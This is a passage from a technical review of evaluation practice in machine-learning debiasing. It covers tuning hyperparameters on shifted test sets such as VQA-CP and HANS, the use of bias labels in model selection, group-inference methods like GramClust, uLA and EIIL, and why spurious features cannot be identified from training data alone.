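| λ = 5 | 51.15 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| λ = 12 | 55.37 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

Researchers who selected λ by the overall test score would choose 12 and beat the best published result in the comparison, 52.01%. Yet on "other" questions, which are hard to answer by guessing, this setting is barely better than no penalty. It also lowers the score on held-out data by 10.5 points, but only 2.7 points of that drop are visible after retraining on VQA v2. The weaker penalty gives more of the improvement the benchmark was meant to measure.

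These results show that a model can score high on VQA-CP without making better use of the image. They don't show that every published method worked by reversing frequencies, and several methods also improved on "other" questions. Teney and colleagues reported the epoch with the best test score, a common practice they call flawed, so their figures are somewhat inflated too. That hardly matters for showing that people can game the benchmark.

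### Training on HANS-like examples

To test the effect of training on examples like those in HANS, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs to MNLI's training set. They generated the pairs from the same 30 sentence patterns as HANS but reused none of its examples. The additions enlarged the training set by only about 8%, but BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS. Its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

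To check whether BERT had simply memorised the patterns, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six patterns and testing on those six. The averages below are calculated from their results for each pattern.

| BERT's training data | Accuracy on traps (%) | Accuracy on true entailments (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 12 | 98 | 55 |
| MNLI and HANS-like examples, tested pattern left out | 56 | 73 | 64 |
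| MNLI and HANS-like examples of all patterns | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only about a fifth of the 45-point improvement carried over to patterns that BERT had not seen in training, and the results varied widely. Accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped rose from 0% to 100% even when that pattern was left out of training. But accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on true entailments of the form "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still contained passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating passives as a sign of non-entailment.

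McCoy and colleagues also tested on an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Training on the HANS-like examples raised accuracy on the dataset's short misleading examples from 28% to 73%, but on its long ones only from 26% to 33%. They suspect the gain was smaller on long examples because most HANS sentences are short.

Adding such examples is a sensible way to correct a known bias, and some of the benefit extended beyond HANS. But it makes HANS an in-distribution test. A score near 100% is then weak evidence of how the model would handle overlap in sentences of a different form, and even weaker evidence of how it would handle biases that nobody has described.

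### Why selection does more harm when the test data are shifted

Tuning on the test set usually does little damage when the test data resemble the training data, although machine learning textbooks forbid it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Tuning on the test set raised average test accuracy by 0.08 to 2.81 points, depending on the model and benchmark. In 35 of 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When they tuned every model this way, the rankings barely changed, and the best model was always the same.

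A shifted test set is different because the best settings for it may not be the best ones for the training distribution. Let a_in(h) be the true accuracy with settings h on data like the training data, and a_out(h) the true accuracy on data like the test set. Let h_in and h_out be the settings that maximise each. If both the validation and test sets are very large, selecting on the test set raises the test score by

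a_out(h_out) − a_out(h_in)

When the two distributions are the same, this difference is zero, so any gain from tuning on the test set is due to chance and shrinks as the datasets grow. When they differ, the gain can stay large no matter how many test examples there are. Among the three penalty strengths in the VQA-CP table, no penalty gives the highest held-out accuracy, while λ = 12 gives the highest test accuracy. Their test accuracies differ by 16.55 points, about six times the largest inflation that Fregonara and colleagues found.

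The model selected on VQA-CP's test set would therefore also do better on new data with the same reversed frequencies. Its higher score is still misleading, because the researchers used information about the shift in an experiment that was supposed to withhold it.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) measured a similar effect in out-of-distribution detection, where a system has to recognise inputs unlike its training data. When researchers fitted a detector with many parameters on the same dataset they used to report its score, it scored 9.78 points higher on ImageNet and 13.67 points higher on CIFAR-100 than a version with nothing to fit. When they left that dataset out of the fitting, the ImageNet gain shrank to 2.52 points and the CIFAR-100 gain became a loss of 6.14. Tuning a single constant on the target dataset inflated scores by 0.52 and 1.53 points, while tuning it on a separate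 validation dataset barely inflated them. The harm depended on how much freedom the researchers had to fit the target dataset.

Even choosing among random seeds can raise a HANS score considerably. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT trained with the product of experts averaged 63.8% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, keeping the best of ten runs would add about 6 points on average, which is comparable to the gains from the early debiasing methods.

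### The missing development set

Researchers tuned on these test sets because HANS and VQA-CP came without a development set that had the same shift, and held-out training data may favour a model that still uses the bias. Clark and colleagues wanted a development set with a related but not identical shift, but none of their datasets had one. So they followed earlier work and tuned one method, a variant of the learned-mixin with an extra penalty, on the test set, and disclosed this as an important caveat. The penalty weights they chose ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across datasets, so a default value would have been hard to find.

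Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues dealt with the problem by reporting two results. With the default setting γ = 2, their debiased focal loss scored 69.26% on HANS. For a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues' tuned method, they also tried five values of γ on HANS. The best, γ = 3, scored 71.95%, and they marked this result as tuned. Because γ = 3 lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.95% to 82.76%, a researcher with only MNLI data would have had no reason to choose it. Their main claim rests on the untuned score, which didn't require using HANS to choose γ.

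They were less strict in their transfer tests on 12 other datasets, where they tuned the strength of debiasing on each target's development data. The improvements they reported therefore show what debiasing can do when some target data are available for tuning.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also built new development sets from MNLI's validation data by keeping the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Researchers can build such a set for a bias they can describe, but it gives little guidance about a different bias, such as word overlap.

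Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training examples and evaluating the same trained model on both those examples and the test set. Accuracy on held-out training data cannot predict accuracy after the shift between training and test data, but some researchers have found it adequate for early stopping and choosing settings. Teney and colleagues also recommend focusing on "other" questions, where the exact setting matters less. When they trained and tested only on these questions, the ordinary model scored 45.96%, and models with penalty strengths from 2 to 6 all scored between 47.52% and 47.95%. A researcher who picked any value in that range without seeing the test scores would have obtained most of the benefit.

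Another option is to split the challenge set, tune on one half and score on the other. *GGSS* (2026) did this for a method that steers a vision-language model's internal activations to reduce bias. The researchers selected the steering strength on four of eight identities and tested it on the other four, then swapped the halves. The selected strength matched their original setting in six of eight cases, and measured bias fell in all eight. Splitting the set prevents the same examples from influencing both the choice and the score. But both halves measure the same bias, so tuning on either one still uses information that a simulation of unknown bias should withhold.

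A validation set with a different shift avoids this problem. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers released, for model selection only, labelled validation data that differed from both the training and test data. Teney and colleagues want future benchmarks to offer several splits with different kinds and degrees of shift. Such data would let researchers choose a method that copes with shifts in general, although they would first have to find or create a suitable bias for validation. Utama and colleagues did something close to this by using an artificial number code to set their tuning rule. Tuning on validation data with labels for the same bias is more common in computer vision, but it gives the method more information about that bias.

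### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers on language inference follow the tuning rule. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) sets aside 750 MultiNLI examples for development and uses HANS only for testing. *DBR* (2025), which proposes a new debiasing method, uses the original tasks' development sets and keeps HANS and PAWS as test sets. In image experiments, Alavi trained for a fixed 40 epochs and kept the last checkpoint, so there was no stopping time to choose. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

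Many researchers across machine learning still tune models on the data they use for the final score. Fregonara and colleagues point out that PyTorch's official ImageNet example keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score, and that researchers commonly report results on that same validation set. This probably inflates the reported scores only slightly, because the validation data resemble the training data.

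The old problems with VQA-CP may persist. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports a score of 60.23% on it, compared with 39.94% for the ordinary model. The researchers stopped training when performance stopped improving, but the paper does not specify which data they used to measure it. They checked ordinary performance on VQA v2 and its predecessor but reported no score on held-out VQA-CP training data. The paper also lists Teney and colleagues' random-image penalty as a competing method, although they had presented it as a warning.

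Adding two more losses to the new method raised its accuracy on number questions from 19.44% to 42.66%, still below the 49.30% from inverted random guesses. On "other" questions, the same losses raised accuracy only from 49.16% to 50.43%. Both scores beat the ordinary model's 45.09%, so reversed frequencies cannot explain all of the method's improvement. Without knowing how the researchers chose the stopping time, readers can't tell how much of the remaining improvement reversed frequencies explain. In *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), Shrestha and colleagues had already asked researchers to disclose whether they used the test distribution for model selection.

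## Bias labels used in choosing hyperparameters

Researchers can withhold bias labels from training and avoid tuning on the challenge test set, but still use the labels to choose hyperparameters. They usually do this with a validation set that records each example's biased feature. They train many versions of a model with different hyperparameters, measure each version's accuracy on every group, and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, so the bias labels determine which model they report.

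Just Train Twice has several settings to tune with bias labels. Liu and colleagues tuned the number of epochs for the first model, the number of times each marked example appears in the second model's training set, the learning rate, and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights). The number of epochs matters because the method relies on the first model learning the bias and little else. When they varied it from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and fell on either side. Finding that range requires bias labels, because worst-group accuracy can't be measured without them.

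### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured this dependence by choosing the hyperparameters again using average validation accuracy, which requires no bias labels. They did the same for Learning from Failure (LfF) and for CVaR DRO, a method that trains on the fraction of examples that currently has the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average (%) | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group (%) | CelebA, tuned for average (%) | CelebA, tuned for worst group (%) |
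|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Ordinary training, tuned for the worst group, reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods therefore did worse when tuned without bias labels than ordinary training did when tuned with them. The comparison leaves out ordinary training tuned for average accuracy, so it can't show whether the methods still help when nobody has bias labels.

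Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing hyperparameters because the worst group is small. On CelebA, Just Train Twice raised accuracy on blond men by 33.9 points, but blond men make up only 0.9% of the training images. In data with the same proportions, that gain adds about 0.3 points to the average. The method's average accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ordinary training, so choosing by average accuracy would favor ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to weaker regularization and longer training. A first model that trains for too long can fit the whole training set, which leaves no errors to mark.

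The labelled validation set can be small, however. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 validation images, a tenth of the standard 1,199, but fell to 76.0% with about 60. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) was enough for 82.2%, slightly more than with the full set. Those images included about nine blond men, if they were as common as in the training data. Labelling the backgrounds of 119 photos takes a few minutes, whereas Group DRO needs bias labels for all 4,795 Waterbirds training images.

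### Changing the weight of each group

Average accuracy weights groups by their size, and worst-group accuracy counts only one of them. Shrestha and colleagues defined a measure that covers a range of weightings:

Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^α

Here p_g is the share of examples in group g and Acc_g is the model's accuracy on that group. The measure is ordinary average accuracy when α is 1 and counts every group equally when α is 0. Values above 1 give the majority more weight than its share of examples, and negative values give smaller groups more weight than larger ones. The measure requires group labels for every value of α except 1.

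Suppose 90% of the examples are biased and 10% are anti-biased. Model A gets 95% of the biased examples and 40% of the anti-biased ones right, while model B gets 80% and 70%.

| α | Weight of the anti-biased group | Model A's score (%) | Model B's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 94.3 | 79.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 89.5 | 79.0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| −1 | 90% | 45.5 | 71.0 |

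Model B has the better weighted score when the anti-biased group has more than a third of the weight, which happens when α is below about 0.32. Changing α changes which errors the researcher treats as important, but not the models themselves.

Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method on CelebA and Biased MNIST, combining three learning rates with three regularization strengths, and selected among them using seven values of α from −1 to 2. A method robust to the choice of validation data should give similar test results for all seven. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied widely with α for most methods, while accuracy on the other groups varied less. Accuracy on blond men varied most for group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, which all receive bias labels during training, so having labels in training evidently does not remove the need for them in selection. Accuracy varied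 least for LNL and IRMv1, but neither improved on ordinary training.

LfF's accuracy varied on both the rare group and the others. Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce its published CelebA results with q, the setting that controls how strongly the first network favours easy examples, at its default of 0.7. That value gave 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the rest. Setting q to 0.1 gave the best unbiased test accuracy. They also point out that Nam and colleagues, who introduced LfF, do not discuss how to tune q or explain how they selected their models.

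On Biased MNIST, the same learning rate and regularization worked best for every method, and other settings lowered accuracy on both majority and minority groups. The best regularization was the weakest of the three, although earlier work had found that group upweighting and Group DRO need strong regularization. Settings that suit one bias may therefore be wrong for a dataset with several, so researchers cannot safely use defaults from another benchmark instead of tuning.

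### Selection with two examples per group

Bias labels are only useful for selection if the validation set contains enough anti-biased examples. In April 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods on small datasets meant to resemble those in medicine. Most had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the more strongly biased versions, the biased feature agreed with the label 98% of the time, which left two validation images in each of the two anti-biased groups and 98 in each of the other two. The researchers selected most models by average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

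A group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. One error on an anti-biased image lowers the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, as much as 49 errors on biased images. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 70% on an anti-biased group and another has 50%. If their errors are independent, the better model scores higher on two images only 47% of the time. The two tie 36% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 17% of the time.

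The uncorrected models show how misleading such a score can be. One of them learned to detect cancer in tissue images from Camelyon17, where the colour cast of the hospital's images correlated with the diagnosis. It misclassified only two validation images, but they were the only two in one of the anti-biased groups, so its group accuracies were 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%, an average of 75%. On a balanced test set of 6,800 images, the average was 55.3%.

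The study's results after correction were also erratic. On a set of synthetic squares, Group DRO reached 61.3% average group accuracy with true group labels and 64.2% with labels from the automatic tool SpRAy. On a set of faces with artificial watermarks, it reached 56.3% with true labels and 59.6% with SpRAy's, even though only 20% of the images SpRAy placed in one rare group belonged there. The researchers think the tiny validation groups are the most likely reason that worse labels sometimes gave better results.

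That is plausible, but it doesn't fit one of their own examples. The method P-ClArC also did better with SpRAy's labels on images of ovarian follicles (78.3% versus 76.6%). The researchers had not reduced that dataset, and its validation set should contain about a dozen images from the smallest group. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain a difference of this size.

One method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels for model selection. It alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and an expert then judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If the model relies on a watermark to detect smiling, for example, the alteration may change the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged. CFKD keeps the model for which the expert most often agrees that the class has changed. It had the highest average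 group accuracy in six of nine tests. However, the expert was a model trained on data without the bias, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked.

### Inferring groups for validation

Researchers can also infer the groups from the data and use them in place of labelled ones. GramClust, from Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, assumes that images with the same bias have a similar visual style. It briefly trains a network on the task, then computes a Gram matrix for each image:

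G = φᵀφ / M

The matrix φ contains the network's responses at M positions in the image, with one column for each kind of feature the layer detects. The Gram matrix G records which features tend to occur together, wherever they appear, and captures texture and colour better than shape. GramClust sorts the training images into clusters with similar Gram matrices. Each combination of cluster and label becomes a pseudo-group, and Group DRO trains the main model on these. The researchers then assign the validation images to the same clusters and choose the hyperparameters that give the highest accuracy on the worst pseudo-group.

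Choosing hyperparameters with pseudo-groups gave 85.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 80.3% on CelebA. Hyperparameters found using true labels gave 85.3% and 77.9%, but they came from earlier work on Group DRO and had not been tuned for GramClust. The comparison therefore shows that pseudo-groups can find good settings, but not that they work as well as a full search with true labels.

Roburin and colleagues report a 24.3-point lead for GramClust over Just Train Twice on CelebA, but they ran Just Train Twice without early stopping, and it scored 56.0%. Liu and colleagues' own result for Just Train Twice is 81.1%, slightly higher than GramClust's. Roburin and colleagues say they made this choice because the early-stopped model has low average accuracy, and GramClust's average is indeed higher, at 93.4% compared with 88.0%.

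Bias labels may also have influenced GramClust's design. Roburin and colleagues compared network layers by checking how well each layer's clusters matched the true backgrounds of the Waterbirds validation images. The best layer's clusters matched 93.4% of the backgrounds, and the main comparison of clustering features uses that layer. If the check guided their choice, the method used bias labels before the label-free tuning began. The number of clusters mattered less, since accuracy dropped only slightly with more than two.

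uLA, the method of Tsirigotis and colleagues, infers groups from a classifier's mistakes instead of visual style. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the training images without their labels, using self-supervised learning. In this case, the network learns to recognise altered versions of the same image.
2. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the label. This classifier should rely on the bias, so its answer b(x) for each image x serves as a substitute for the bias label.
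3. Starting from the pretrained network, train the main model with an adjustment to its score for each label.
4. Use the linear classifier's answers again to choose the settings and the stopping time.

In step 3, if h(x)_y is the main model's score for label y, training uses

p(y | x) ∝ exp( h(x)_y + η · log p(y | b(x)) )

The last term reflects how often label y occurs in training when the linear classifier predicts b(x), and η sets the strength of the adjustment. As with the product of experts, the main model gains little from repeating what the bias predicts. The adjustment applies only during training.

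For step 4, uLA divides the validation set into cells, one for each combination of true label and linear classifier's answer, and averages the main model's accuracy over the cells. With two labels, there are four cells. If the main model scores 98% and 96% where the classifier is right, and 70% and 60% where it is wrong, the average is 81%, even if the last two cells contain very few images. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues instead used the lowest cell accuracy, 60% in this example, because they found it more suitable for tasks with few labels. They probably needed bias labels or test scores to discover this, so their choice of rule may reflect some knowledge of the bias.

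The table compares uLA with methods that use bias labels to choose hyperparameters. LC (logit correction) makes an adjustment similar to uLA's but trains its biased network alongside the main one. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a first model relied on, then trains again. It does no tuning on validation data.

| Method | Use of bias labels | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
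|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and selection | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| LC | Selection | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| Just Train Twice | Selection | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary training, stronger baseline | Selection | 86.7 | 77.8 |
| uLA | None | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4 | 78.0 |

uLA came within about five points of the best methods that use labels, and on CelebA it beat Just Train Twice. The CelebA result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. uLA's advantage is also not due to selection alone, since it starts from different pretrained features on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it used a network pretrained on ImageNet, as earlier methods had.

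The ordinary training results in the table come from other researchers, and on Waterbirds they match Just Train Twice. Choosing hyperparameters with bias labels can therefore produce a large gain even when the training method does nothing about bias. Tsirigotis and colleagues also list the weaker baseline of 72.6% and 47.2% as using no bias labels, but those figures come from Liu and colleagues, who also tuned ordinary training for worst-group accuracy. A baseline tuned without bias labels might score lower, which would make uLA's improvement larger.

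Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the selection rule more directly on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in which the type of image corruption predicts the object. They trained models with many settings on data in which 1% of the examples were anti-biased, then compared each model's validation score with its accuracy on balanced test data. The correlation was 0.82. It was 0.69 when they instead built the biased classifier with ordinary supervised training, though the confidence intervals overlap. A supervised network can fit the training set completely, in which case its predictions contain little information about the bias and the validation score is little more than ordinary accuracy.

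uLA reached 62.5% on that version of the dataset, compared with 38.3% for Group DRO. With only 0.5% anti-biased examples, it scored 34.4%, about the same as LC's 34.6%. The correlation test therefore comes from a setting where uLA works especially well. Its selection rule also depends on the same assumption as its training. If the linear classifier misses the bias, the main model may keep it, and the validation score will not reveal the problem.

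### Whether the bias still counts as unknown

Researchers still use bias labels to choose hyperparameters. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose hyperparameters for every method they compared by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The methods included ordinary training and mixup, which their own summary lists as needing no group labels at any stage. They state this rule openly, and applying it to every method makes the comparison more even. The results show how well each method can do when the bias is known during hyperparameter selection.

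Reported accuracies for the same method can differ widely even when papers choose hyperparameters by the same rule. For Just Train Twice, Park and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 72.0% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA, taken from the 2023 benchmark *Change is Hard*. Liu and colleagues had reported 86.7% and 81.1%. Both sets of results came from tuning with labels.

Other recent work relies less on these labels. CHORD, for example, uses none in its validation data. But the reproducibility study used group labels to choose hyperparameters for every method except CFKD. These papers are too few to show which practice is more common.

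Bias labels can also influence hyperparameters that are copied from earlier work. According to Roburin and colleagues, two methods that infer their own training groups, EIIL and GEORGE, used hyperparameters from the original Group DRO experiments, where they had been chosen with true group labels. A researcher who copies those values benefits from the labels without handling them. A balanced validation set has a similar effect. In one of Park and colleagues' datasets, colour predicts the digit class in training but not in validation, so even selecting by average validation accuracy favours a model that ignores colour.

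The argument for allowing a small labelled set is mainly practical. Many biases are easy to label once someone has noticed them, and Just Train Twice needed only 119 labelled images on Waterbirds. A hospital that knows its scans come from two machines can record which machine scanned a few hundred of its patients. It would need those records anyway to check that the final model works on scans from both. A method that avoids labelling the training set saves such a user work, and tuning it for worst-group accuracy is sensible.

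But the hospital can only do this because it already suspects that the machines introduce a bias. Liu and colleagues concede that their method "still requires the practitioner to be aware of any spurious correlations" and to define the groups accordingly. Labels for one bias may also lead to poor hyperparameter choices when the data contain another, as in the two-bias experiment by Ghaznavi and colleagues.

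The second argument is decisive for experiments that simulate unknown bias. The 86.7% for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds is an estimate of what a user can achieve after identifying the background as a problem and labelling some validation images. It is little evidence of how well the method handles a bias that nobody has noticed. The 62.5% from tuning for average accuracy is a closer estimate for that case, though it may be too pessimistic, because researchers without labels have better ways to tune. Utama and colleagues chose their shallow model's sample size and number of epochs with a rule based on an artificial bias, and GramClust and uLA select models using inferred groups.

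## Whether biased examples can be identified from the training data alone

GramClust and uLA replace bias labels with groups that they infer from the training set. This can only be reliable if the inputs and labels contain enough information to tell a biased feature from a genuine one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in general they do not. Two causal processes can produce identical training data even when the genuine feature in one is the biased feature in the other, so a method that identifies the features correctly for one process will misidentify them for the other.

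### Two explanations for the same data

Lin and colleagues' example has a binary label and two binary features. In the images they built from it, the features are a handwritten digit's shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. The data come equally from two environments (sources or conditions of collection), but nobody recorded which environment each data point came from.

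In one explanation, shape is the genuine feature. Each shape is equally likely, and the label matches the shape 75% of the time. The colour then depends on the label, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, for an average of 85%.

In the other explanation, colour is the genuine feature. Each colour is equally likely, and the label matches the colour 85% of the time. The shape depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% on average.

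Both explanations make the biased feature depend only on the label and the environment. Whether it matches the label is therefore independent of whether the genuine feature does, and the probabilities multiply:

| Features that match the label | Calculation | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.2125 |
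| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.0375 |

The products are the same whichever feature came first. The two labels are also equally common in every row, so the full distributions match. More data would only give more precise estimates of the same four numbers.

Which examples count as anti-biased depends on which attribute is treated as the bias. They are the 15% whose colour does not match the label if the bias is colour, or the 25% whose shape does not match if it is shape. An image whose shape matches the label but whose colour does not is anti-biased in the first case and biased in the second.

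A record of the environments would make it possible to tell the two explanations apart, because the genuine feature's link to the label stays the same across environments. In the first explanation, shape is the genuine feature. It matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour's match rate changes from 80% to 90%. In the second, colour is the genuine feature. It matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape's match rate changes from 80% to 70%.

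Theorem 1 in *ZIN* extends the example to datasets that mix several environments without recording them. It assumes that a causal process generates the data, that the genuine features are the direct causes of the label, and that the input preserves all the information in both the genuine and the biased features. For any distribution of inputs and labels produced this way, another causal process produces the same distribution, but in that process at least one of the biased features is genuine.

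The proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. With one genuine feature g, one biased feature b and a label y,

P(g, b, y) = P(b) · P(y | b) · P(g | y, b)

The right-hand side can be read as a procedure that draws the biased feature b, then a label given b, then the genuine feature given both. This produces the same data, but now b is the cause of the label.

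The theorem does not require the alternative process to be plausible. For Waterbirds, the background could determine whether a bird is a waterbird. Anyone who knows what "waterbird" means would reject that, but they would be using knowledge that the dataset does not contain. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but methods can still succeed on particular datasets where their assumptions happen to hold.

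### Inferring groups from a biased model

EIIL shows how such an assumption works in practice. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, designed it for data without recorded environments. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model, called the reference model.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model's features are as unstable as possible, meaning that the same features go with very different labels in each.
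3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using a method such as IRM, which looks for features whose link to the label is stable, or Group DRO.

For a model's features Φ(x), stability means that the average label is the same in both environments whenever the features take the same value h:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, environment 1] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, environment 2]

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the bias, this condition is violated most when the biased examples are in one environment and the anti-biased examples are in the other. In that case, Step 2 finds exactly the groups a debiasing method needs.

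Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on two sets of coloured digits with the feature shares derived above. Shape was the genuine feature in one set and colour in the other. In the test data, the biased feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Test accuracy (%) | Shape genuine | Colour genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
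| IRM, given the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the genuine feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL relied on shape in both sets, and Learning from Failure relied mainly on colour. Each method's training accuracy was similar on the two sets (72.5% and 74.0% for EIIL, 76.7% and 76.6% for Learning from Failure), which suggests that it learned nearly the same rule from both. Only IRM, which received the true environments, did well on both sets.

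Learning from Failure behaved much like ordinary training, even though it is designed to counter the feature a network learns first. Label noise may be the reason. When shape is the genuine feature, a quarter of the labels contradict it, and the method may give those examples extra weight too.

EIIL removes the feature that the ordinary model prefers, so it helps only if that feature is the bias. Creager and colleagues found this limit by varying the label noise on coloured digits. With more than 20% noise, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10%, shape was the better predictor, and ordinary training did well while EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, but writing that rule requires knowing the bias.

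Simulated data from Lin and colleagues show the same pattern. The genuine feature matched the label at a constant rate, while the biased feature's rate changed halfway through the period the data cover. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy across four test environments.

| Genuine feature matches label (%) | Biased feature matches label, average (%) | Ordinary training (%) | EIIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
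| 90 | 85 | 57.3 | 16.8 |
| 90 | 90 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| 90 | 95 | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| 80 | 85 | 25.8 | 49.2 |
| 80 | 90 | 15.1 | 56.4 |
| 80 | 95 | 7.6 | 59.4 |

EIIL did worse than ordinary training only in the first row, where the genuine feature was the better predictor.

### Whether biases are simpler than the task

Methods for unknown biases usually tell the bias from the task by assuming that the bias is easier to learn. This assumption works well on Waterbirds. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true group labels. EIIL worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early, probably because networks learn backgrounds first. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* reports a similar gain from marking examples automatically, from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels.

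These successes may reflect the benchmark more than biases in general. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) argue that the biases in standard benchmarks are much simpler than the tasks. They built artificial data from strings of +1s and −1s to control how hard the task feature and the biased feature were to learn. In one version, each feature was a parity, the product of a set of these numbers, which a network cannot easily learn piece by piece. In the other, each was a staircase, the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which a network can learn one term at a time.

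With parities, the network learned the bias (a product of four numbers) well before the task (a product of ten). Just Train Twice and SPARE, which both rely on early learning, could then identify the anti-biased examples. With staircases, the network learned the two features at the same time, even though the bias was simpler, with seven terms to the task's fourteen.

Qiu and colleagues measured detection by dividing the number of examples that were both marked and truly anti-biased by the number that were either. This overlap never reached 0.5 on staircases or on a set of images made by stacking two pictures. Low overlap alone does not prove failure, since figures from Liu and colleagues imply an overlap of only about 0.3 on Waterbirds, where Just Train Twice worked. Stronger evidence of failure is that giving the marked examples extra weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

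Complex biases can still do damage. Qiu and colleagues found that even a bias almost as complex as the task slowed the learning of the genuine feature. Suppose part of a network has fully learned a bias that matches the label in a share λ of the examples. In their analysis, the gradient that teaches the rest of the network the genuine feature is then multiplied by

4λ(1 − λ)

This factor is 0.36 when λ is 90% and 0.04 when it is 99%. It does not depend on how complex the bias is.

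The assumption can also fail when the genuine signal is simple, as with the digits whose true feature was colour. Sentiment classification is a more natural example. In each of two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten word patterns that strongly predicted the label. These patterns are simple, but words like "wonderful" predict a positive review because they express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. A shallow model would learn these patterns quickly, and a debiasing method would then give less weight to many reviews that illustrate the task well.

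How strongly a feature predicts the label does not distinguish spurious features from genuine ones. *FiLoRA* (2026) compares human-annotated features in real datasets by their mutual information with the label, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. In MM-IMDb, where the task is to predict a film's genre from its poster and plot, appearance and setting were more informative about the genre than several mostly genuine features. In RAVDESS, a set of recordings of acted emotions, facial expressions and superficial visual features were about equally informative.

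### When no anti-biased examples exist

Even a method that assumes the correct bias cannot find anti-biased examples that are missing from the training set. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a test of this problem, sMPI3D, from photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The model has to recognise the object's shape. Each shape appears in only some of the six colours in the training data, but in all six equally often in the test data. If the training set has red cubes but no blue ones, a model can learn that blue objects are never cubes, and no training image contradicts this.

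| Accuracy (%) | 2 colours per shape | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images with a combination seen in training | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Ordinary training | 31.9 | 47.7 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| Group DRO (uses colour labels) | 31.2 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
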